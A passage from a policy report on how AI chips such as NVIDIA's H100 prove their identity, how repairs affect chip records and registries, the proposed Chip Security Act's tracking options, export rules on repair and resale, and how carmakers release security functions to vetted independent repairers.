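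**Battery safety** is similar. A phone can stop charging an overheating battery, whoever made it, and Oregon's exception for batteries after a "thermal event" allows this. An unfamiliar serial number is a much weaker sign of danger and justifies a warning at most. **Counterfeits** that are merely poor quality should be accurately recorded, so that the owner and any later buyer know what is in the device.

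Newag's safety argument also supports keeping records. In March 2023, the company recommended that the Polish authorities make train owners document all work on control software, verify once that the software was intact, and seal the connectors used for servicing. Inspectors could use these measures to find bad or unauthorized work by any workshop, including Newag's own, without software that disables a train because of where it has been parked.

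## How an AI chip proves its identity, and what a repair changes

A current AI chip leaves the factory with a secret key that identifies only the chip, whatever board or server it is in. Most repairs therefore leave the chip's identity intact but make some other record false, usually one that links the chip to a board, a server or an owner. Some of AMD's server processors are an exception, because certain server makers permanently lock them to their own boards.

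NVIDIA's H100, a data-center accelerator, is a good example because outside researchers have studied its identity checks closely. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, describes a very similar arrangement for its newer Blackwell chips.

### From the factory to the server

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each chip's fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that can be set only once. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key.

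A checker must be able to trace that certificate to a signature it already trusts. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study that intercepted the traffic between the H100 and its driver (the software that controls it), found that the chip provides a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA signs the root certificate at the top of the chain. The certificates below it include one for the chip model, one for the unit that certifies individual chips, and the chip's own device identity certificate.

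The chip signs the fifth certificate itself. This certificate covers a second key, the attestation key, which the chip derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its hardware. New firmware can therefore give the chip a new attestation key, but the device identity key stays the same for the chip's life.

When a server starts a protected job, the attestation exchange runs roughly as follows:

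1. The checking software collects two certificates from the chip and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one.
2. It verifies the signatures in the chain and asks NVIDIA's status service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It requests a report from the chip, which the chip signs with its attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the digital fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
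4. It downloads the approved fingerprints from NVIDIA and compares them with the report.
5. If everything matches, the user can release the job's data and decryption keys to the machine.

The status service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, so a checker that reuses stored responses might accept a chip for up to a day after it is revoked.

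NVIDIA built this system for confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a chip without trusting the cloud company that runs it. A chip doing ordinary work doesn't currently have to pass the attestation exchange. Revoking its certificate would shut it out of confidential jobs but presumably wouldn't stop it from training a model for an owner who never asks for attestation.

A regulator would be relying on the system for something it wasn't designed to do. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that it doesn't establish where the machine is. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, also put sophisticated physical attacks outside its scope. Excluding them is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly worries about the provider's software, but less reassuring for a government that suspects the chip's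 owner, who may have physical access to the chip for as long as they like.

AMD's server processors use a similar chain, in which each processor derives its signing key from fused secrets and its firmware version. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind those keys from one generation of processors, which let them forge attestation reports for the affected chips. The flaw they exploited was in the firmware rather than the method of deriving keys, and AMD patched it.

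### How much depends on NVIDIA

A data center can run the checking software itself, but it still needs data from NVIDIA. According to Intel, which offers its own attestation service, even its local checker for NVIDIA chips gets the approved fingerprints and revocation status from NVIDIA. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that users would soon need an account and an access key for these services.

NVIDIA also runs an online service that does the whole check for the customer. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA collects the IP address behind each request and the chip's unique identity. The company could use these to compile a rough list of which chips have appeared on which networks. The list would have large gaps because it would cover only owners who use the service. IP addresses are also weak evidence of location.

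### Chip, module, board, server and owner

For a registry, a GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip), the board it sits on and the whole server are different things, and a repair can separate them. People often use "GPU" to mean any of the three.

The **chip** is the piece of silicon with the fused key. It sits on a **module**, a small circuit board that also carries power components. The module normally has a serial number on a label and in a memory chip. In a typical H100 server, eight modules plug into one **baseboard**.

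Some NVIDIA systems also have a separate security chip, called an external root of trust, that checks firmware before the GPU starts. The security chip's identity belongs to whichever board carries it. NVIDIA (2026) supports only its own certificates for these chips, so a repairer couldn't certify a blank replacement.

The **server** has its own identities, including the keys in its main processors. Many machines also have a TPM, a small security chip that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. NVIDIA's switch trays, the drawers of networking equipment in its racks, come with a TPM key that the factory has certified.

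A GPU usually holds no record of its owner, but some networking hardware has room for one. On the ConnectX-8 network adapter, the factory's certificate chain occupies the first slot, and customers can put their own chains in the others, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A company selling its adapter could remove its own certificates without changing the factory identity.

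A design from the Open Compute Project, through which companies share plans for data-center hardware, lets several organizations certify the same device at once, each for its own purposes. An owner can tie its certificate to a particular configuration and firmware. If a repair changes either, the certificate stops working until somebody restores the earlier state. The project calls this deactivation, to distinguish it from revocation, which is permanent. This suits repairs well because a machine in an unfamiliar state loses the owner's approval but keeps its factory identity.

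Software can also link a chip to a server without writing anything permanent into either. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which the server's Intel processor puts the GPUs' attestation report inside its own signed statement, along with data about the server. The statement shows which GPUs the processor was working with at that moment. If a repair replaces a GPU, the next statement lists the new one, and nobody has to undo the old link.

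### What each repair changes

The table applies these distinctions to an H100-type server. It assumes that the operator, the company running the data center, also owns the machine.

| Repair | What keeps its identity | What record becomes false | Who can correct it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware reload | Everything. The chip may derive a new attestation key | Which firmware the chip runs | The operator, by running attestation again. Only NVIDIA can approve new firmware |
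| Memory or power-component rework | Everything, if the original chip stays on its module | The module's repair history and list of parts | The repairer or operator. NVIDIA for its own warranty record |
| Module exchange | Baseboard, server and owner. The old chip and module take their identities with them | Which chip is in the server, and where the old chip is | The operator, in its inventory. The server maker, in its service record |
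| Baseboard exchange | All eight chips and modules, the server and the owner | Which board the modules are on | The operator. Only NVIDIA can certify the new board's security chip, if it has one |
| Moving a chip to another module's circuit board | The chip | Which chip a module's serial number refers to | The operator, in its inventory. Only NVIDIA can change the factory record |
| Scrapping for parts | Every chip, module or board that still works | That the parts are in service at their old address | The operator. Only NVIDIA can revoke a dead chip's certificate |

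The H100's identity hinders repair much less than that of the iPhone's fingerprint sensor, whose key matches only one phone. The H100's key is tied only to the chip, and any checker that trusts NVIDIA can recognize it. An independent repairer can move a working module to another server of the same type, and attestation should succeed without anyone's approval.

NVIDIA has the most control over firmware. The chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so a repairer can reload an official version but can't write a replacement. NVIDIA can also revoke a version, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who get a revocation error for a driver or firmware version to switch to an unrevoked one. The chip keeps its identity throughout, so a checker needs to distinguish revoked firmware from a revoked chip.

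Memory faults often need no repair, because the chip can substitute a spare row when a row of memory cells fails. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois, where engineers replaced a GPU only if these substitutions failed repeatedly. On an H100, the main memory shares a package with the chip, so replacing it separately is rarely practical, and a permanent fault usually requires a new module. Power components are easier to replace. Attestation covers firmware and settings, so it probably wouldn't reveal that a power component had been changed. This is convenient for an honest repairer, but it also means that a clean report doesn't rule out tampering with the module.

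Moving a chip to another module's circuit board causes the worst confusion. Suppose a repairer takes a good chip from a module with burned-out power circuits and solders it onto the board of a module whose chip has died. The repaired module now has the dead chip's serial number on its label and the good chip's key inside. A registry that relied on serial numbers would list the dead chip as working and lose track of the good one. Relying on keys instead would keep both records correct, provided someone reported the dead chip. Using the label to identify chips for governance would therefore be a mistake.

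Operators already keep most of the records that need updating after a repair. *Aurora* (2025) describes the central database of components, firmware versions, failures and maintenance for Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora supercomputer. Such databases exist to keep the machine running, and an operator who wanted to hide a chip could edit them. NVIDIA's certificates are much harder to falsify, but they don't record where the chip is or who owns it. No one has a record that is both complete and hard to falsify.

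### Platform Secure Boot

The closest thing to parts pairing in servers is an AMD feature called Platform Secure Boot. It protects against malicious motherboard firmware, which can survive even if the owner erases the disks and reinstalls everything. An AMD server processor contains a small security processor that can check the motherboard's firmware before the machine starts. For this check, it needs a record of whose signature to accept.

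AMD ships its processors unlocked, but a server maker can enable a feature on its boards that locks a processor to the maker's firmware-signing key. The board does this by setting one-time fuses in the processor, AMD told ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware. From then on, the processor works only with boards that use the same key.

ServeTheHome came across this by accident in 2018. It had tested a low-end AMD processor in a Dell server, and afterwards the processor wouldn't work in its other machines. The site could swap processors between Supermicro and Tyan servers only if they had never been in the Dell. Lenovo uses the lock too. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* describes a customer who discovered only after buying several workstations that their processors were locked to Lenovo.

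The lock causes little trouble for repairs within one brand. If a Dell motherboard fails, the owner can move the processor to another Dell board with the same signing key. The lock matters most for resale. Large data centers often use servers that wouldn't suit anyone else, so recyclers remove the processors and sell them separately. A locked processor looks like an unlocked one and comes with no record of its history. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* advises sellers to write down which server each processor came from.

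Dell acknowledged the trade-off, but told the site that reusing a processor in another brand of server was a "rather limited use case" and that it preferred to err on the side of security. Such reuse may be rare among Dell's direct customers, many of whom never upgrade a server or sell its parts themselves. But they still lose some money, because a recycler will pay less for a processor that fits only one brand.

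Dell's rival HPE first indicated that it used AMD's feature, then corrected itself and said that it puts the permanent key in its own management chip on the motherboard. That chip checks the firmware, and the processor can still be moved to another motherboard. Dell's method may protect better against tampering with the management chip. Still, HPE sells its design as secure, which suggests that checking firmware doesn't require locking the processor, the most valuable part.

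ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* proposes letting an owner blow all the remaining fuses. The processor would then work in any machine with PSB turned off, but never again in one with it turned on. This would preserve most of the resale value, and a buyer who needed the protection could tell that the processor no longer offered it. The site had earlier noted that a careless buyer might put such a processor in a server meant to be secure, and suggested a visible mark on the part.

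Colorado's ban on pairing might not cover this lock, even on new equipment. The law concerns software that identifies a component by a unique identifier, but Platform Secure Boot checks a signing key that a manufacturer may use on thousands of boards. A server maker could therefore argue that nothing in the process is unique to one component. An owner could answer that the effect is the same, since a working processor won't run. The wording could let a manufacturer avoid the ban by locking a part to a whole brand instead of a single machine, though that would be an odd result.

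### How often the records would change

A registry that follows chips through repairs has to handle a steady flow of changes. The usual starting point is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta published the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions while it trained a language model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, 148 of them came from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. If each had meant a new GPU, the yearly replacement rate would have been

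(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 percent.

A data center with 100,000 chips would then replace about 25 a day.

This is probably too high, because many interruptions end with a restart. *Leto* (2026) cites ByteDance's finding that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs. In a study of a 256-GPU system, the figure was 73 percent. Both figures include software failures, so neither is the share of faulty GPUs that recovered. Cui and colleagues at Illinois found that one common type of GPU error required a reboot of the whole server, which does not change any chip's identity.

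Meta's newer data seem to show a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory and faulty GPU computation caused 205 of the 678 interruptions, or 30 percent. With eight GPUs per server, those 205 interruptions correspond to about 3 percent of GPUs a year, or 9 a day for every 100,000. Another 122 interruptions involved devices on the servers' internal data connections, some of which were GPUs. Counting all 122 as GPU failures would raise the rate to 5 percent a year.

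But the same paper estimates that a job with 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. That is nearly three times what the smaller job's rate implies. If GPUs also caused 30 percent of these failures, they would cause 24 a day, which is almost exactly the old figure, so the newer data don't rule out 9 percent.

Few operators publish counts of replacements. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year on a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs of a 2017 model. Only 8 of the incidents required a new part. Those 8 equal 6 percent of the number of GPUs, though some of the failed parts were processors or network cards. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported much higher hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. Those rates probably apply to whole servers, which have many more parts that can fail.

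Warranty data are of limited help. TweakTown reported that NVIDIA's warranty claims rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025, and from 0.17 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 percent in the last. These figures measure the dollar value of claims rather than the number of chips, and they don't separate gaming cards from data-center equipment.

Operators also move working chips. About 16 percent of the GPUs in Titan, a U.S. supercomputer, were moved between nodes (individual computers) while it ran from 2012 to 2019, according to *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025). At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 6 moves a day. A registry that tied each chip to a server would have to track these moves, but one that recorded only the building could ignore most of them.

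A reasonable estimate is therefore 9 to 25 replacements a day for every 100,000 chips. Each replacement affects two registry entries, since one chip leaves the server and another takes its place. A national registry of 10 million chips would have to process 900 to 2,500 replacements a day. If each took an official half an hour, 2,500 a day would require more than 150 full-time staff, so most updates would have to be automatic.

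*SIGMA* (2025) reports that in a training cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, how long a server repair took depended mainly on when the outside company that serviced the accelerators was available. If the operator also had to wait for the manufacturer to approve a new record for each repaired chip, it would need even more spares to keep the same number of chips running.

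## Chip-tracking rules and the pressure from repair and resale

The Chip Security Act would require some way to check that smugglers haven't diverted exported AI chips to countries such as China. Congressional leaders have agreed to include it in this year's defense bill. The act exempts chips inside the United States and doesn't tell the government to require chips that work only if they pass a check, so it should seldom conflict with state repair laws. It would affect repair mostly indirectly, because a chip that nobody can account for after a repair might work perfectly and still be hard to sell or move lawfully outside the United States.

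### What the bill would require

The most detailed recent version is Representative Huizenga's proposed amendment to the House defense bill, dated June 28. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer to a new user within a foreign country. The rule would cover data-center GPUs and similar products but exclude central processors, including the server processors that some manufacturers lock with Platform Secure Boot.

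The term "mechanism" is broader than it sounds. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for, if the company is based in the United States or Commerce considers it reliable
- ping-based location verification, using software or firmware
- anything else that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination.

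The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" come from a manager rather than from a chip with a secret key. Commerce could also vary the requirements by region and company. For example, a large American cloud company might only have to vouch for its chips in Ireland, while a small reseller in Malaysia might have to use pings.

Commerce could, but would not have to, keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current user. It could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. That list doesn't include repairers, so if one replaced a module, the record would be correct only if the owner or the new module's supplier reported the change.

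Huizenga also included several limits. Nothing in the text directs Commerce to:

- require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area)
- require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware
- apply the rules to chips in the United States.

These clauses are weaker than a ban, because not directing Commerce to do something is different from forbidding it. The text leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. It also orders a study of stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", to be completed within two years. Commerce may then require the mechanisms it considers appropriate. A future administration could argue that this allows a check that disables chips. Opponents could reply, with good reason, that Congress would hardly have singled out kill switches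 if it meant to leave the choice open.

If the president signed this version at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report its plans to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by the end of the year. It could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that these deadlines are far too long. Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an owner might have time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The second problem is more serious, and repair makes it worse, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can say that the missing chips are at a workshop.

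### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an earlier version in March. Huizenga then submitted the June text to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the full House may vote on. The House had passed its defense bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but it is unclear whether the House adopted Huizenga's amendment.

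That question matters less now, because the two chambers have been negotiating a joint text. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's package of agreed changes would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed.

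As of December 4, the final text was due within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests companies will still have alternatives to location pings. The wording on repair could easily have changed since June.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

The Commerce Department will have to decide which methods to accept. The best recent evidence comes from a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three researchers, described the findings in an October interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The interview cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected.

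The team compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and pings. An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

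To compare pings with physical inspections, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That result doesn't depend on any single assumption, though it does depend on the range of assumptions the team tried. It also concerns value for money, not how much smuggling either method would stop. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that no one can know how much smuggling they would deter. He recommended supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

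The June text would accept company statements, which aren't among the five methods. They would probably suit a company with a reputation to lose better than a reseller that could soon close.

Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a data center in Kuala Lumpur from a workshop across town. The imprecision helps repairers, because a regulator that only wants to know which country a chip is in has no reason to track which server it is in or to bind it to one.

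### When a tracked chip breaks

A dead chip can't respond to a ping. Under the June text, Commerce could require companies to report any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that it hasn't been diverted, but would have to allow "reasonable time", as determined by Commerce, to "verify or repair" the mechanism. The phrase refers to repairing the mechanism, not the chip, but with pings this will often mean repairing the chip, since its firmware and key produce the reply.

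Suppose owners had 30 days to account for a silent chip. At the earlier estimate of 9 to 25 replacements a day per 100,000 chips, 270 to 750 of every 100,000 would be silent at any time if each failed chip stayed silent for the full 30 days. A much shorter period would overwhelm Commerce with reports of ordinary breakdowns, but a long one would give smugglers time to declare working chips broken and ship them abroad before anyone asked to see them.

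A successful repair could also distort the distance measurement. Light in optical fiber takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, so if a replacement network card or new firmware added one millisecond to the reply, the chip could appear up to 60 miles farther away. Extra delay can't make a chip seem closer. A repaired chip might fail to prove that it was in the right country, and its owner would need time to find out why.

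The provision on company statements deals with repair more directly. A U.S. company that wants to vouch for its own chips must certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. The text qualifies "repair" with "to the extent such repair is conducted by or under the direct supervision of" the company or its subsidiaries.

The clause could mean that the company certifies only the repairs it does or supervises, without restricting other repairs. It could also mean that the company must do or supervise every repair if it wants to use this option. The wording fits the first reading better, but the requirement of "continuous" control has nearly the same effect as the second, because a company could hardly claim continuous control over a chip while it was in someone else's workshop.

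Either way, the clause doesn't give the chip's manufacturer a monopoly on repairs. The company doing the vouching will often be a data-center operator, and an independent technician working in its building under its supervision should qualify. Sending a module back to NVIDIA might be harder to fit under the clause, since the operator wouldn't be supervising NVIDIA's technicians. Commerce could settle this by adding a sentence to its rules that treats a documented return to any approved workshop as continuous control.

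### Where tracking and repair laws could meet

State repair laws govern equipment sold or used in the state, while the June text governs chips abroad. A technician in Denver, where Colorado's law covers servers, would therefore rarely have to think about both, though several developments could change that.

**Shared firmware** could do so without any new law. A manufacturer would probably rather maintain one version than separate ones for domestic and exported chips, so chips in Denver might get the location check too. If that check blocked a working module after a repair, it might break Colorado's pairing ban. The manufacturer couldn't easily point to federal law as the reason, because the June text sets no requirements for chips in the United States.

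Resale could create a less obvious problem. If the Denver technician repairs an accelerator and its owner later sells it to a buyer in Japan, the chip would then need a working security mechanism. If only the manufacturer could restore that mechanism after the repair, the owner might be unable to sell the chip abroad, even though it remained fully usable in the United States. Colorado's law might not help, since it lets manufacturers of digital equipment withhold tools that reset security locks.

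**Foreign repair laws** would apply to the same machines as the export rules. Under the June text, Commerce must be flexible in countries with laws on data privacy or keeping data in the country, but the text doesn't mention repair laws. The EU's draft server rules would give professional repairers a right to any software needed to make a paired replacement part fully functional. If a server in Dublin rejected a new module until someone enrolled it in a tracking system, EU law could require the manufacturer to provide the enrollment software, while American export law gave it a reason to refuse. This is probably the most likely direct conflict, if the EU adopts the draft and the manufacturer ties tracking to particular parts.

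Tracking chips inside the United States would require another act of Congress or some separate legal authority. An international agreement could lead to domestic tracking, since most registry proposals would cover chips wherever they are. If the new rules conflicted with Colorado's ban, repairers would have only the protections that Congress or the Commerce Department wrote into those rules.

A check that disables chips would cause the sharpest conflict. If the chip keeps running, a mistake in its record is an inconvenience that the owner can correct later. If the check stops the chip, a server failure or a lost document could idle a working machine. Idle machines proved expensive for the operator of the Newag trains.

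### The business of repairing and reselling AI chips

Independent maintenance of data-center equipment is an established business. Companies such as Park Place Technologies maintain servers and storage systems after the manufacturer's warranty ends. Server warranties often last three years, so many H100 machines bought in 2023 will go out of warranty in 2026, and demand for independent repair should start to grow around then.

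A large supply of used chips will probably follow. Amazon spreads the cost of many of its servers over five years and Meta over five and a half, so chips bought in 2023 would be written off around 2028. Owners don't necessarily sell equipment once it is written off, but it becomes easier to part with. The second-hand cluster in *DumpsterCluster* shows that an accelerator can still be useful after its first owner gives it up.

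Under the June text, each resale to a new user abroad would require a tracking mechanism at the time of resale. A university in Brazil that bought 200 used GPUs would have to accept audits or pings unless Commerce considered it reliable enough to vouch for the chips itself. A seller that vouches for its chips must keep control of their disposal, so it may find it simpler to shred a used chip than to show who will hold it next. Recyclers similarly shred working phones whose locks nobody can remove. Clear rules for transferring responsibility to the buyer would avoid much of this waste.

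Independent repairers in China already work on chips that the United States doesn't allow to be exported there. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies were repairing advanced NVIDIA chips. One company in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 a month, usually for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each (about $1,400 to $2,800). It tested the chips in a room that could hold 256 servers. NVIDIA replied that only it and its approved partners could provide the support customers need.

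This repair trade matters to export enforcement because it keeps smuggled chips in use. If 450,000 smuggled chips failed at the rate estimated earlier, roughly 15,000 to 41,000 would fail each year, and without repairs the smuggled stock would shrink by about 3 to 9 percent a year. A company repairing 500 chips a month could handle 6,000 of those failures. Officials therefore have reason to worry about the spread of repair tools and manuals. But the Shenzhen companies evidently manage without NVIDIA's help, so withholding tools from repairers in Denver or Dublin would inconvenience them without doing much to stop the trade.

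American export rules already treat repair as something to control. One exception in the Export Administration Regulations, called RPL, allows companies to send replacement parts abroad without a license, subject to several conditions:

- The original equipment must have been lawfully exported.
- Each new part must replace one old part, and must not improve the equipment.
- The sender can't ship extra parts to be stored as spares.
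- The old part must be destroyed or returned to the supplier.

Another regulation forbids anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. The exception works reasonably well for a manufacturer that ships a new module and takes back the broken one. It suits independent repairers much less, because they depend on stocks of spares and on dead modules they can strip for parts. These rules predate the chip-tracking debate and already push foreign repairs toward the original supplier.

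Congress may soon go further with the machines that make chips. Faisal reports that the MATCH Act, one of the other two bills joining the defense package, would require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get U.S. permission before servicing restricted equipment in China. An earlier version would have banned it. Lawmakers understand that advanced equipment loses its value if nobody can maintain it, and they could apply the same idea to AI chips.

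### What NVIDIA and its industry say

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled that NVIDIA's own staff had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". This account rests on Foster's memory alone, since NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

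NVIDIA's recent actions support Foster, however. On November 30, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for U.S. government audits. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number of chips smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

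NVIDIA has much more firmly opposed features that disable chips. In 2025 it said that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It also has a commercial reason, since foreign customers may not buy chips that the US government can turn off. Both reasons make it an ally of repairers on this point.

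### Will AI chips repeat the phone conflict?

The incentives around AI chips differ from those around phones in several ways.

| | Phones | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main buyers | Individuals, who accept the manufacturer's terms | A few very large companies, and many smaller ones |
| Who wants the identity | The manufacturer, and owners worried about theft | Governments, and customers who rent chips from a cloud company |
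| What the identity has to match | Often one particular phone | A country or a registered holder |
| What the manufacturer gains by controlling repair | Sales of parts and new phones | Service contracts, and fewer used chips competing with new ones |

The strongest reason to expect less conflict is the power of the largest buyers. Two of NVIDIA's direct customers, a category that includes server manufacturers, accounted for 39 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025. A customer of that size can demand spare modules, diagnostic software and the right to use its own technicians. It can also threaten to buy from AMD or design its own chips, which gives it leverage that an individual iPhone owner lacks.

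The Commerce Department also wants a chip to stay in its record after a repair, whoever does the work. Apple can benefit when independent repairs are difficult, but Commerce gains nothing when a repaired chip drops out of the record. Current technology allows a repaired chip to stay in the record because an H100's key isn't tied to a board or server.

But those large buyers negotiate for themselves. NVIDIA is imposing Fleet Intelligence on neoclouds, which generally have less bargaining power, and buyers of second-hand chips have even less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there must join NVIDIA's monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Tying partner status to tracking is a sensible way to fight smuggling, and a manufacturer could tie it to approved repairs in the same way. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia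 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free, so the burden on a small cloud company would come from such conditions.

A manufacturer could shut out rival repairers purely out of legal caution. The June text treats breaches as violations of the main export-control law, which carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years for willful offenders, while Oregon's maximum penalty for breaking its pairing ban is $1,000 a day. A cautious lawyer at a chip company would advise against giving outsiders any tool that could reset a tracking mechanism. Because this would also benefit the company's service division, an observer would struggle to tell whether the company was acting out of caution or self-interest.

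Apple's parts pairing began with the fingerprint sensor alone and later expanded to other parts, which also suggests that a narrow security measure can spread. Chip manufacturers could likewise start with a location check and then add conditions about firmware, modules and approved workshops, each defensible by itself.

A close repeat of the phone conflict seems unlikely as long as the law doesn't require chips to stop working. A more realistic danger is that chips will run normally but lose their recognized identity, which would mostly hurt small operators and second-hand buyers outside the United States. The Commerce Department could prevent much of this by requiring manufacturers, in its rules, to restore the tracking mechanism on any lawfully held chip, no matter who repaired it.

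## How car and tractor makers release security functions to independent repairers

A modern car starts only with a key that its immobilizer, an electronic anti-theft system, recognizes. Anyone who replaces a key, the immobilizer or certain control units (the small computers that run the engine, brakes and other systems) must match the new part to the car. A repairer who does this needs almost the same access as a thief who wants to add a key. Carmakers in the United States and Europe give independent repairers this access once an outside body has vetted them. For years, the tractor maker John Deere gave its full repair software only to its dealers.

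### The U.S. registry

The National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a nonprofit, runs a registry of locksmiths and mechanics whom carmakers trust with security functions. According to NASTF's *VSP Registry (SDRM)*, members can buy key codes, immobilizer codes, PINs and special software access from carmakers' websites. Many carmakers also ask for a member's credentials before allowing an immobilizer reset, some kinds of programming, or access through a secure gateway, which separates a car's diagnostic socket from its internal network. One carmaker asks for them before selling theft-related parts.

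Applicants need proof that their business is active, a locksmith license if their area requires one, and at least $1 million of liability insurance, according to NASTF's *What documentation do I need to provide?* They also need two professional references who aren't relatives. NASTF (2023) grants access to individuals, not organizations, so a shop's mechanics can't share a login. Membership costs $425 every two years and involves a background check, according to Autobody News' *Bridge OEM Collision Repair Info Gap, Prevent High-Tech Car Theft with NASTF*. Applicants who fail the check get back all but $75. Those who lied, or whom NASTF had suspended before, get nothing back under NASTF's *Returns and Refunds Policy*. NASTF's *VSP Registry & Secure Data Release Model Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025) includes an appeal procedure for rejected applicants.

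Suppose a driver loses the only key to a car and calls a locksmith who belongs to the registry. The locksmith checks the driver's license and proof of ownership, such as the registration or title, then buys the code from the carmaker and programs a new key. The locksmith must also complete a form and upload both documents for each transaction. According to NASTF's *Choosing a D-1 Form*, an account locks if a transaction stays unresolved for more than five days.

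The five-day limit suggests that the locksmith can finish the job first and file the form later, so the driver doesn't have to wait for the paperwork. A dishonest member could get a code before anyone looked at the documents. But NASTF would know who had requested the code and for which car, and the member would risk losing a credential and probably a business.

A shop with no members in NASTF's registry can hire one, who then files the form with the vehicle's details and the owner's license number, according to NASTF's *Contracting D1*. This option matters because the registry is fairly small. It had almost 4,000 members in May 2019, a few months after NASTF relaunched it, partly to stop people from sharing credentials. The relaunch went badly at first, and NASTF received several times as many applications as it had expected.

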